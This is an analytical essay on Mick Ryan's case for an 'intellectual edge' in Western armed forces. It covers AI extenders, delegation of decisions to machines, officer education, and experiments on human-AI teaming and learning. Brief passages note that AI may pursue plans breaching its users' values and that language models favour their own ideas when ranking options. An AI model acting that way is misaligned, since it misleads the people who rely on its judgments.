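# Mick Ryan on artificial intelligence and the intellectual edge of military professionals

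## What is the "intellectual edge", and why did Ryan think armed forces needed one?

Mick Ryan is a retired major general of the Australian Army who writes about strategy, technology and the education of officers. Between 2017 and 2020, while still in uniform, he argued that Western armed forces were losing the advantages they had long relied on and would have to out-think their opponents, using artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the mental work. He had served in East Timor, Iraq and Afghanistan, commanded the army's 1st Brigade in Darwin, and run the army's training and doctrine from February 2016 to October 2017. In that job he wrote the Ryan Review, which Policy Forum's profile *Mick Ryan* describes as a fundamental review of how the army handled education, training, doctrine and lessons learned. In January 2018 he took command of the Australian Defence College in Canberra, according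 to the biography under his 2020 op-ed, *Ensuring Australia’s platform superiority is backed by intellectual superiority*. His later books include *War Transformed* (2022), on how armed forces should change, and *White Sun War* (2023), a novel about a war over Taiwan. The host of the podcast *Technology and Security* introduced him as a senior fellow at the Sydney think tank the Lowy Institute, a fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, and an adviser to several companies.

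Professional military education is the schooling in strategy, operations, command and ethics that officers receive throughout their careers. It differs from training, which teaches a particular skill, such as gunnery or flying. In 2018 the Australian Defence College described five stages of this education between cadet and general.

Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks. For example, a program that translates text can't pick out vehicles in photographs. In *Intellectual Preparation for Future War*, Ryan (2018) assumed AI no more capable than this. Decision-support software filters information, or proposes and compares options, while a person decides. Ryan's examples were Amazon and Netflix, which combine a customer's past choices with those of millions of others to suggest what to pick next. A military version might search hours of video for the few minutes a commander needs to see,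 or compare several plans against what the staff know of the enemy.

He made his case in these texts:

- **11 December 2017 to 23 January 2018:** three essays in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, on human-machine teaming, which means organising people, robots and AI so that each does part of a shared task. They are *Building a Future* (2017), *Integrating Humans and Machines* and *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*.
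- **April 2018:** *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, and a companion article, Defense One's *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018).
- **3 July 2018:** *Intellectual Preparation for Future War*, in War on the Rocks, on AI and the education of officers.
- **March 2019:** *An Australian Intellectual Edge for Conflict and Competition in the 21st Century* (2019), a 14-page paper in the Australian National University's Centre of Gravity series.
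- **September 2019:** *Extending the intellectual edge with artificial intelligence*, in the first issue of the *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies*.
- **February 2020:** *The Intellectual Edge* (2020), in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly.

### From a small army to a general argument

The idea began as a response to a problem facing the Australian Army. Tom McDermott (2017), writing in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, described how the army's training and doctrine staff arrived at the idea while drafting an education strategy. Australia had only 8.5 million citizens fit for military service, so its army would always be small for the region. The army had made up for this with better equipment, but other states and armed groups could now get sophisticated equipment too. It had a clear plan for modernising its machines but no equivalent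 for its people, and the Ryan Review had concluded that army culture placed limited value on intellect.

A year later, *The Value Proposition for Developing a Future Intellectual Edge* (Ryan, 2018) extended the reasoning to Western forces in general, again based on their small size and shrinking technological lead. The March 2019 paper turned this argument into policy advice. According to its executive summary, Australia faced a capability gap unrelated to equipment, because its forces would often be smaller than an adversary's and "only occasionally technologically dominant". Ryan wanted the next Defence White Paper to adopt the intellectual edge as a policy goal, with resources out to 2030, and the defence department to count military education as a capability in its own right.

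In September 2019 Ryan laid out the whole argument. Reduced to its premises, it runs as follows:

1. Armed forces exist to gain advantage over opponents, and advantage has historically come from geography, technology, mass or intellect.
2. Western forces can no longer rely on geography, technology or mass.
3. They must therefore invest in intellect.

Most of his evidence supports the second premise. He argued that distance protects countries less than it did, because communications are instant and ships, aircraft and people can go almost anywhere, and that geography has hardly mattered so far in space and cyberspace. Australia's 2000 Defence White Paper called the country secure "thanks to our geography"; the 2016 edition dropped the phrase. He also argued that the West's technological lead, which had lasted several centuries, had narrowed and that any new lead would be short. To describe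 such short leads, he borrowed the term "transient advantage" from Rita McGrath, who writes on competitive strategy in business.

Ryan used US figures to show the decline in mass. In the decade after 1989, the Army fell from nearly 800,000 regular soldiers to just under 500,000. The Navy went from 592 active ships at the end of the Cold War to 275 in 2016. Western countries had also lost much of their capacity to switch industry to making weapons, "at least at the start of any conflict". He concluded that this left intellect as "the only remaining source available" or, as he put it in the Joint Force Quarterly essay, "the only other option".

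The list has since changed. In *Out Thinking Our Adversaries*, a talk at West Point in April 2025, Ryan (2025) counted five sources of advantage: geography, mass, time, technology and intellect.

### The individual edge and the institutional edge

Ryan described an individual's intellectual edge as the capacity to "creatively out-think and out-plan potential adversaries". It comes from many years of training, education and experience, and from a habit of studying alone. He thought it would increasingly depend on AI as well, because people could not keep up with the pace of events unaided, however much schooling they had. He preferred AI-extenders, which enlarge a person's own thinking and do not act independently. In his op-ed he added that a sharp mind is pointless if its owner cannot influence other people.

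The institutional edge is an organisation's capacity to use its members' different minds to work on problems too large for any one of them. The problems Ryan had in mind were the design of the force, its concepts for fighting, its logistics, and its choice of whom to promote. The critic Ulas Yildirim gives an example in *The role of culture in developing the intellectual edge* (The Forge, 2020). Between the world wars, France and Germany had roughly the same tank technology. The French built heavily armoured tanks without radios, to move slowly in support of infantry along a continuous front. The Germans built lighter tanks with radios, to break through and keep going. Germany's early advantage came from its concept for using tanks. No single officer could have produced that advantage, because it also depended on other people ordering the radios.

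Institutions can also make poor collective judgments. Peter Layton (2022), reviewing *War Transformed* in the *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies*, pointed to Australia's 2016 Defence White Paper. The government concluded in its 2020 update that the white paper's assessment of the strategic environment was wrong. Layton linked that mistake to the cancellation of a major project and the turn to nuclear-powered submarines.

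Layton admired the book, but he was not sure that the two halves of the edge fit together. Ryan wanted an organisational vision to guide the whole institution. Layton observed that organisations value teamwork, which requires a degree of conformity that can stifle the creative and critical thinking the individual edge depends on. He saw a similar problem in Ryan's treatment of leaders, since an officer who is good at influencing and directing people may be poor at out-thinking an enemy. Both objections concern the definition of the edge, and Layton did not address whether geography, technology and mass have really failed.

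### Does the elimination work?

Ryan's argument by elimination works only if his list of sources of advantage is complete, and his own count went from four to five. Neither version includes allies, a strange omission for Australia, which, as Yildirim noted, has kept close to a major power ever since Federation. The argument also requires that the other sources no longer provide an edge, but a source can decline without being exhausted. A navy with 275 ships still has considerable mass. The main problem is that the failure of three sources would show only that Western forces need a fourth, not that they can get it.

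Ryan's intellectual edge means thinking better than an opponent, but opponents can educate their officers too. He argues that technology gives only brief advantages because others soon acquire it, yet a syllabus is much cheaper to acquire than a stealth fighter. Within months of his Joint Force Quarterly essay, a Taiwanese defence ministry journal had printed a Chinese translation. Taiwan is hardly an adversary of the West, but anyone could read the original online. The essay did not compare Western officers' education with that of Chinese or Russian officers, and without such a comparison the claim that intellect offers the West a lead is only a hope.

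Ryan's best defence is that a culture is harder to copy than a syllabus. Dima Adamsky's study of military innovation, which Yildirim draws on, offers some support. Soviet theorists saw early how new weapons could change conventional war, but an authoritarian military structure kept their forces from acting on the insight. An opponent might likewise read all the right books and still be unable to use them. But Adamsky also found the Americans blindly reliant on technology and the Israelis prone to anti-intellectualism. If the intellectual edge depends on culture, those forces would find it hard to build too.

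Michael Evans, who holds a chair in military studies at Ryan's old college, gives reason to doubt that the West starts ahead. His essay, in the same issue as Layton's review, covers two other books and does not discuss Ryan. It harshly criticises Western officers, who in his view prefer tactics and leave the theory of war to civilian scholars. He could name only five world-class military theorists in Western uniform since 1945. He discusses Chinese strategic thought from Sun Tzu to Mao Zedong only to show how its conception of war differs from the Western one, and we cannot infer from those classic works what Chinese colonels learn today. Evans also does not show that officers who read theory win more battles. Still, if he is even partly right, the fourth source is in no better condition than the other three.

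Yildirim called the "only option" reasoning an oversimplification. He added that the idea was old, citing sociologists of the military from the 1950s onwards, and that by singling out AI its supporters risked falling back on the faith in technology they meant to escape. The complaint about AI has some merit, because Ryan wrote that AI would bring the technological and intellectual sources of advantage together. An edge that relies on AI therefore relies partly on technology, which he had just described as a fading source of advantage. The complaint that he ignored culture is weaker, since Ryan repeatedly called for a military culture that celebrates its best thinkers as it does its elite athletes.

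### Mass, drones and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a hard test of the claim about mass. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have come to depend on very large numbers of drones and on the factories that replace them. Ryan had anticipated much of this. In *Building a Future* he argued that robots and AI could give countries with small, elderly or declining populations far more mass than their numbers would suggest. He wrote that a good quadcopter cost about $1,000, so the price of one high-end helicopter might buy a million of them. A million would actually cost a billion dollars, many times the price of a helicopter, but he was right that the same money would buy far more drones than helicopters. In the second essay he imagined each soldier controlling a fleet of air and ground machines, and called this a solution to one of the most enduring challenges for small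 militaries.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 argument. If cheap machines let a small country buy mass, then mass is still available to Western forces and they have neglected it. Ryan's qualification about the *start* of a conflict also suggests this, because a country with idle factories can get them running if the war lasts long enough.

Mass does not necessarily decide wars. Cheap drones are available to everybody, as Ryan stressed in 2017 with the example of the Islamic State's unmanned vehicles in Mosul. When both sides have many drones, the numbers partly cancel out and skill in using them counts for more. Ryan made the same point about AI in 2018, writing that if all sides have it, "the race will go to the intellectually swift." This holds only while the numbers stay close. In the introduction to *War Transformed*, Ryan (2022), in *People in Future Competition*, quoted the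 historian Paul Kennedy on the wars of the nineteenth century to show what happens to powers that fail to adapt. In the same passage, Kennedy observed that the winning generals made grievous blunders, but that these never cancelled out their side's advantage in trained manpower, supply, organisation and economic base. Training and organisation are part of what Ryan calls the institutional edge, but supply and the economic base are separate advantages that made up for a lot of bad thinking.

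### Intellect as the thing that binds

In the same texts, Ryan makes a better argument than the one by elimination. He wrote in September 2019 that the edge can "bind other marginal sources of strength into a greater whole", and in the op-ed he spoke of using it to "leverage strength in other areas". The introduction to *War Transformed* argues that technology is largely a level playing field, and that a decisive advantage comes from the way people combine it with new ideas and new organisations. One of his illustrations is Philip of Macedon, whose ideas made his mass and technology more effective. Philip gave the Greek phalanx six-metre pikes, added cavalry and light catapults, and by 338 BC had conquered the southern Greek states.

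This version doesn't require the other sources to be in decline, and the war in Ukraine doesn't contradict it, since someone still has to work out how to use a hundred thousand drones. But it has a consequence that Ryan does not draw. If intellect *replaces* mass, a force that has lost its mass should put its money into education. If it *multiplies* mass, a smaller force gains less from each improvement in its thinking, so it should rebuild its stocks of weapons too. Ryan moves between the two positions without choosing. The second is easier to believe, but it doesn't support the phrase "only remaining source".

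It also leaves open how much a force should spend on education and how much on munitions. McDermott answered that professional development is "a cheap date in comparison with major programs", but its low cost is only a reason to try it and doesn't show what it yields. In November 2018 Ryan wrote that military institutions would have to prove that investment in the edge leads to a more effective fighting force. In the essays that followed, he argued for the edge using historical examples and the judgement of other scholars, but offered no measurement of whether such investment makes a force more effective.

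## Which thinking did he give to machines, and which to people?

Ryan argued that armed forces keep adding sensors and links between them, so the flow of information grows, but people can absorb no more of it than before. In The Strategy Bridge in January 2018, he concluded: "The slowest element in decision-making is becoming the human decision maker." He proposed pairing human decision makers with software that collates the data and presents what matters.

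In the same essay he named the areas "where the art of war demands humans": gathering intelligence from human sources, analysing intelligence, training and education, planning, and above all command and leadership. Robots would take on vehicle repair, and AI would handle routine resupply, network management and movement schedules. In July 2018 Ryan added to the human list the invention of new organisations and ways of fighting, which he called "the domain of humans, not machines". By September 2019, however, he wanted AI to help with planning and much of the analysis.

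### From the notebook to the AI-extender

Ryan set out the new arrangement in a September 2019 article published by the Australian Department of Defence. Its theory comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and looks up the address in it when he wants to visit a museum. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Ryan's example was a mathematician's pen and paper, and he thought GPS and computers did something similar for soldiers. In his summary, a tool counts as part of the mind only if its information is highly accessible, reliable and constantly available.

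Constant availability is hard to guarantee in a war. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) assumes that future headquarters will have to work with scattered units and poor or broken communications. An extender that runs on a distant server would stop supporting its user's thinking just when the fighting got worse.

Clark and Chalmers also required that Otto accept what he reads in the notebook without checking it, a condition Ryan left out. Ryan wanted soldiers to know enough about AI to check its quality, which is in tension with the theory he had chosen. An officer who never checks the software's output has an extended mind in the full sense but no protection against errors, while one who checks every output is treating the software as an adviser.

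José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, applied the idea to AI. They observed that people usually picture AI as a separate system whose goals must match ours, although much of it is built into tools that do nothing on their own. They placed extenders on a continuum from external systems loosely tied to the user to skills the brain has absorbed so fully that it no longer needs the tool. Ryan, who thanked Vold for her advice on military uses, made a sharper distinction, writing that the AI in an extender has no autonomy and is "truly an extension, rather than an independent agent".

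Ryan took another term, "System 3", from the American strategist Frank Hoffman. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had distinguished System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Hoffman (2019), in *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, suggested that teaming with machines might get the best out of both, and called the result System 3. He thought data might improve what Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called *coup d'oeil*, a commander's ability to see at a glance what others would find only after long study. But Hoffman described no mechanism and cited no experiment, and he added that "we need to know a lot more about AI-enabled cognition". He also warned that a headquarters with a corrupted database would be more likely to miscalculate. Ryan used the term in 2019 and 2020 without explaining how System 3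 would work.

### The five functions in one planning task

Ryan chose five functions to start with: memory, attention and search, comprehension and expression, planning and deciding, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Suppose, in an example that is not Ryan's, that a battlegroup has to move 120 vehicles across a river before dawn. According to The Cove, a battlegroup headquarters has ten to fifteen staff who advise the commander on matters such as intelligence, operations, logistics and communications. The commander has about twenty years' experience.

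Ryan proposed a chatbot that would help tactical leaders with recall. A staff officer could ask it what happened at earlier crossings on a stretch of river, and it would retrieve the reports along with the current fuel state. The officer would still have to judge whether a crossing in the dry season is any guide to tonight's. Under the same heading, Ryan also cited research on stimulating the brain and Elon Musk's implant company, Neuralink.

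For attention and search, the software goes through hours of drone video and radio traffic and flags fresh tracks leading into a wood near the far bank. Ryan justified this function by arguing that people often recognise an important fact only in hindsight, as the "failure of imagination" before the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed. But the officer chooses what the software looks for, and can also fail to imagine what matters. For example, a search for vehicles won't reveal that the local fishermen have all stayed at home.

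Comprehension and expression covers turning data into meaning. The software translates what villagers say about a ford upstream and estimates a 30% chance that enemy guns can reach the bridge. The officer decides whether to believe the villagers and whether 30% is too high.

To prepare the plan, the software next calculates how long the column will take to pass along each route. With 50 metres between vehicles, the column is about six kilometres long, so at ten kilometres an hour it needs 36 minutes to pass over the bridge. The software also tests three plans against likely enemy reactions. The commander picks one, decides what losses are acceptable and is responsible for the result. Ryan expected such tools to draw on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. He thought the application to wargaming was "obvious",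 but training a network to spot fake plans doesn't by itself teach it how to defeat an enemy's plan.

Metacognition comes after the crossing, which took 70 minutes. The software finds that this staff has underestimated its timings in four of its last five plans. Ryan hoped such feedback would leave organisations "less susceptible to self-deception", but people still have to accept the criticism and change the habit.

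He proposed the same functions for strategy. The most convincing use is a mundane one, recording why earlier officers made their decisions. Officers change jobs every few years and take their knowledge with them, so such a record would help with any policy that outlasts a posting. Vold has since argued in *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* that AI could improve leaders' memory, planning and modelling of other minds when they decide whether to use force.

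Ryan summed up his aim as replacing "some lower order human cognitive functions" with purpose-built AI. That phrase fits looking up fuel states and timing a column, but not comparing plans or examining one's own reasoning, which are among the hardest things a staff college teaches. Vold was more open about how far the handover might go. The Digital Leadership Forum's *Using AI To Extend Human Cognitive Capabilities with Dr Karina Vold* (2019) reported a talk in which she proposed offloading memory and quantitative and logical reasoning to free people for creative tasks, and offloading decisions because people have biases they don't notice.

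### No autonomy, but delegation "out of necessity"

An extender leaves every decision with its user, but in January 2018 Ryan had expected machines to make many of the decisions in war. He wrote in The Strategy Bridge that more and more functions would "move beyond human comprehension", and that forces might have to delegate them to autonomous systems "out of necessity". He expected the speed of these systems to push people further up the chain of command. Machines might do all the tactical fighting, while people kept a role in policy, strategy and the running of campaigns. A month earlier, also in The Strategy Bridge, he had written that armies would be tempted to give machines more authority to avoid losing to opponents who did. In 2020 he wrote that humans and machines "may be truly equal partners" in many of the mental aspects of war. These positions are hard to reconcile, since an extender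 such as Otto's notebook is part of its user rather than an equal partner.

They can't be reconciled by leaving battles to machines and strategy to people with extenders, because Ryan's own article puts extenders into tactical units as well. There, he wrote, events may move too fast for "even the most exceptional humans" to comprehend, so the software would alert commanders and offer "initial pathways for decision-making". But a commander who can't follow what is happening has no grounds for rejecting the pathway, so the software has in effect made the decision. Ryan also allowed for systems with a human "on the loop", which are autonomous by any ordinary definition because they act by themselves unless a person steps in.

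A more generous reading is that Ryan saw the extender as a way to hold off delegating decisions to machines. He wrote in 2019 that people must master AI support if they are to "retain a full measure of decision-authority" as operations speed up. On this reading, he consistently saw delegation as a danger and hoped to avoid it, which depends on whether people with better tools can keep pace. Contributors to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, doubt that they can. They expect machine-speed systems to cancel any modest advantages people have in making decisions, as overloaded officers start to bundle choices together to get through them all.

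That prediction is plausible for missile defence, where a decision may take seconds. It is much less plausible for the river crossing, which leaves a night for planning, or for a defence budget, which takes a year. The slowest element in a decision is a problem only when deciding first brings an advantage. Ryan tended to write as if speed mattered everywhere, which made delegation look more inevitable than it is.

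### What he reserved for people

Ryan's most basic safeguard was that people must remain responsible for what autonomous systems do, "at least in the foreseeable future". He reached this conclusion in the last of his essays for The Strategy Bridge. There he cited some philosophers' argument that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does once it can change its own rules as it learns. He also cited the reply that such a gap in responsibility would result from human choices, not from complicated technology.

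He also warned that AI may be "comfortable" with strategies that breach the values, ethics or objectives of its users. Software that searches for the plan most likely to win will not rule out one that starves a town unless somebody has programmed it to. He gave a milder example from aviation. In many accidents involving automation, the crew was trying to do one thing, such as stay on the approach path, while the flight computer was doing another, such as aborting the landing. Ryan wanted policymakers and senior officers to decide how much influence AI should have on strategy. As a partial model for trust, he suggested mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a task without telling them how to do it. The model is only partial because a commander can question a human subordinate about her reasons and, if necessary, court-martial her.

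In 2019 Ryan called for "checkpoints" to keep the use of AI in line with an institution's values. He didn't say who would run them, when they would apply or whether they could stop an operation. He was more specific in a 2025 speech, *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, where he listed decisions that "may be 'carved out'" so that AI is never the final arbiter: the use of lethal force, life-saving medical treatment, and crucial strategic and political choices.

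The list is sensible, but making a person the "final arbiter" is weak protection. Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action. They argue that having a person act on the software's advice doesn't necessarily preserve human judgment, since people under time pressure can't easily verify what it recommends. In the river crossing, the commander is the final arbiter among three plans, but she had no chance to choose any plan the software had discarded.

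### Do people and machines decide better together?

The extender depends on the testable assumption that a person with AI thinks better than a person without it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which gave 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

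Two of the experiments show why. In one, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the software alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when to overrule the software. In the other, which involved identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the software 73%, but together they reached 90% because the people knew enough to judge when to follow the software's advice.

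Combining people with AI hurt performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones, although the creative gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits poorly with Ryan's view that AI should support decisions and people should keep the creative work. However, most of the experiments tested single judgments and used software far weaker than today's.

Later trials point in a similar direction. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half use GPT-4. The doctors with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product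 ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Giving individuals AI improved their results by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for giving them a human colleague. That is encouraging for a small headquarters, but the trial had no group in which AI worked alone.

These experiments support both Ryan's case for extenders and his fear of delegation. If law or policy requires a person to make the choice, the relevant comparison is between officers with the tool and officers without it, and the extender looks worthwhile. If a force is free to delegate, the comparison with AI alone also matters, and wherever the software does better by itself, involving an officer lowers performance. The experiments also suggest that buying good software and posting good officers won't be enough. Ryan Quandt's *Human-AI Teaming* reports that the US National Academies of Sciences likewise concluded that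 the performance of individual members doesn't guarantee a successful team.

Evidence from actual military planning is thinner. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long war game in May 2025 in which the US Army War College used a commercial planning tool called Donovan. Donovan could not calculate. When asked for movement times, it produced a plausible answer from its data, so the 36 minutes in the river example would have been a guess. It also reasoned poorly about terrain and couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless somebody managed its memory. These are the functions that Ryan and Vold most wanted to hand over to machines. An ordinary route-planning program could have calculated the movement time, while Donovan could at least attempt the "higher" work of drafting a fluent plan.

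This was one product in one game, and its worst faults are fixable. A language model can pass its arithmetic to ordinary software, and Wilcox and Pfaff blame the lack of improvement on a contract that had no money for further development. Their other objection would apply even to a perfect tool. They quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and infer that people who drop out of key parts of the process lose some of the benefit. A staff that received its plan from software in six minutes may not know what to do when a bridge collapses, as it would if it had spent six hours arguing about the river.

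### Is creativity still a human preserve?

In 2018 Ryan could safely treat coming up with new ideas as work for people, but that is harder to do now. When professionals at Procter & Gamble were inventing products, AI helped a person working alone more than a human colleague did.

Language models tend to favour their own output when judging ideas, which is a serious defect in a tool used to rank courses of action that include its own.

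How much creative work machines can take over probably depends on whether the results can be checked. Software can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts and the software will still identify a correct one. Nobody can check a campaign plan that way before the campaign. If this is right, machines can take the problems with checkable answers and people keep the rest, though both kinds can require creativity. Machines could time a column's movement or invent a better radio code, while people would still decide whether a river is worth crossing, at least for now.

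Ryan's division could accommodate that change, but it would need regular revision. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo warns against preparing people for tasks that machines can't yet do, because such tasks may run out sooner than expected.

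## How did he want officers to be educated?

Ryan's division of labour works only if officers know when to overrule the software, and he expected military schools to teach them this. In War on the Rocks in July 2018, he proposed that the schools teach officers about AI, use AI to teach them everything else, and try out new ways of fighting.

### Teaching officers about AI

Ryan wanted the first change because AI is often a "black box". An intelligence officer, for example, can't open up a program to see why it marked one wood as a likely hiding place for tanks and ignored the next. Ryan concluded that forces need informed users as well as engineers, because the users shape what the software does and can check the quality of its output.

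He took the structure of this workforce from a British report, which recommended a mix of people with a basic understanding, more informed users, and specialists. People at almost every rank would need AI literacy, by which he meant knowing what AI is good for, how to check its quality and how to combine it with human intelligence.

Western military colleges generally taught three subjects: national security policy and strategy; joint warfighting, in which the army, navy and air force operate together; and command, leadership and ethics. Ryan wanted a fourth, covering technological literacy, the ethics of advanced technology, and procurement and logistics. Officers would study it from their first days in uniform until they reached senior rank.

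Opacity is an awkward argument for widespread AI literacy, though, because if the engineers can't see why a program reached its answer, a major who has taken a short course can't either. She can still test the program by giving it problems whose answers she already knows and noticing what kind of mistakes it makes, but that takes knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of AI.

*A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (Woessner, 2025) unintentionally gives an example. Matthew Woessner, a dean at the US National Defense University, asked ChatGPT about the morality of dropping atomic bombs on Japan. It answered that the Geneva Convention binds a country even when its enemy commits atrocities. He quoted the convention's text against it until it made concessions, and he tells the story to show how much work this took even for an experienced academic. But the article he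 quotes, on nationals of states outside the convention, comes from the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, signed four years after the bombs fell. His scepticism about AI didn't expose this problem, but some knowledge of the convention's history would have.

### Learning with AI

The second change would give every recruit an AI "lifelong learning partner" to keep throughout their career. Tutoring software would imitate one-to-one teaching. Instructors would have their own assistant, which would exchange information with the students' partners and suggest how to tailor lessons. Eventually, software might compare personnel records with doctrine libraries and course designs to find what each officer had failed to learn.

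Ryan also wanted harder opponents in exercises. Most military simulators in 2018 taught skills such as gunnery, driving and flying, and the few for senior officers generally needed many people in the background to supply the inputs. AI could do some of that work and play a cleverer enemy. Teachers have begun to try this. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, Lacey (2025) described a chatbot he had built from Xi Jinping's speeches and biography to play the Chinese leader in wargames at the US Marine Corps University. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) held its first conference on AI in analytical wargaming in September. Such opponents are quick and tireless, but they aren't necessarily realistic, because a chatbot built on what Xi says in public may be a poor guide to what he would order in private.

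### Schools as laboratories, and the fake tanks

Under the third change, educated officers would develop new concepts for how people and machines could fight together and test them in wargames. The results would influence equipment, organisation and careers. To show how military jobs change, Ryan pointed out that armies in 1913 had many cavalrymen but no tank crewmen.

Three months earlier he had set out a wider programme on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in The Strategist's *Building a brilliant ADF* (2018) (the ADF is the Australian Defence Force). It had four imperatives:

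- educate defence and other national security staff about AI;
- explore its uses more boldly, including in strategic decisions;
- work more closely with universities and allies;
- eventually, draw up a national plan for AI research and industry, modelled on Australia's plan for naval shipbuilding.

Ryan's boldest idea, which came under exploration, was to rehearse with imagined AI, as the German army had practised with fake tanks between the world wars. The Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from owning tanks, but mock-ups let officers work out how armour, infantry and artillery should operate together. A college could copy this cheaply by having a major behind a screen play the part of planning software that doesn't exist yet.

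The Germans knew what a tank was, which weakens the analogy. Ryan had only narrow AI in mind, so a college that took his advice would probably have practised with an imaginary image sorter rather than a program that writes staff papers. That might still have helped, since officers who have reorganised their headquarters around one new machine should find it easier to do so for another.

### Many small bets

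By 2020 Ryan had a plan for educating officers throughout their careers. Officers typically spent a year at staff college and, many years later, a year at a war college. Ryan called these "larger bets", because each course had to prepare officers for a decade or so that nobody could foresee. He preferred a series of "small bets" made up of short and long residential courses, online learning, and collections of material for self-study. All officers would share a common curriculum as the "backbone", and the rest of each officer's programme would vary. He thought forces might have to re-educate entire generations of leaders within five to ten years.

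ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 is a good argument for short courses throughout a career. An officer who had left staff college that summer had learned nothing about it and might not return to full-time study for years. Ryan cited Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's finding that commanders between the world wars led innovation better if they had kept studying throughout their careers. That is suggestive, but curious officers may simply be more likely both to keep studying and to innovate. A year away from a job also gives an officer time to read, whereas an online module has to be fitted around work.

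Ryan's design included simple tabletop wargames as well as digital methods. The Australian Defence College had found these games highly effective for teaching officers to plan with allies and other government agencies. Ryan also valued civilian universities because they might expose officers to views that contradicted official policy.

Ryan said the reforms would need support from senior leaders, investment in new curricula and disciplined implementation, but he gave no costs or teaching hours and did not say what should be cut to make room for the fourth subject. If a 40-week course divided its time equally, going from three subjects to four would take more than three weeks from each of the old ones. History would be easy to cut. Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle?*, recall that the military analyst Jan Bloch declared in 1901 that new technology had made studying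 history useless. Ryan is unlikely to have wanted history cut, since he constantly argues from it.

He also proposed no measure of success. A college could plant errors in a set of software outputs and count how many its students catch before and after the course. Without a test like this, an institution could claim that anyone who had attended a slide presentation had "basic literacy".

### What generative AI did to the plan

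Ryan expected students to use AI tutors that their institution issued and controlled. Instead, they got general chatbots that would write an essay as well as explain one. In his 2018 essay, Ryan worried about algorithms that were biased or malfunctioned, but not about students avoiding learning by using ones that worked as intended.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both kinds of tool on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the unaided test that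 followed. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than those without AI, so the safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce the gain Ryan hoped for from a tutor.

The best support for his tutoring idea comes from a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) had expert tutors check every message from a model trained for teaching. Pupils who had this help got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given written hints. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, but matching them would still be valuable. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change. The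 trial didn't test the model working alone with a student, as Ryan's lifelong partner would.

Ordinary chatbots can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of them asked the chatbot to explain things. The half a dozen or so who had it do the work handed in much better essays, but their advantage had vanished a week later, which is weak evidence by itself because the group was so small. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an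 average gain of 0.19.

A larger study of adults found the same division. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed in other ways, but their scores on a test beforehand were similar.

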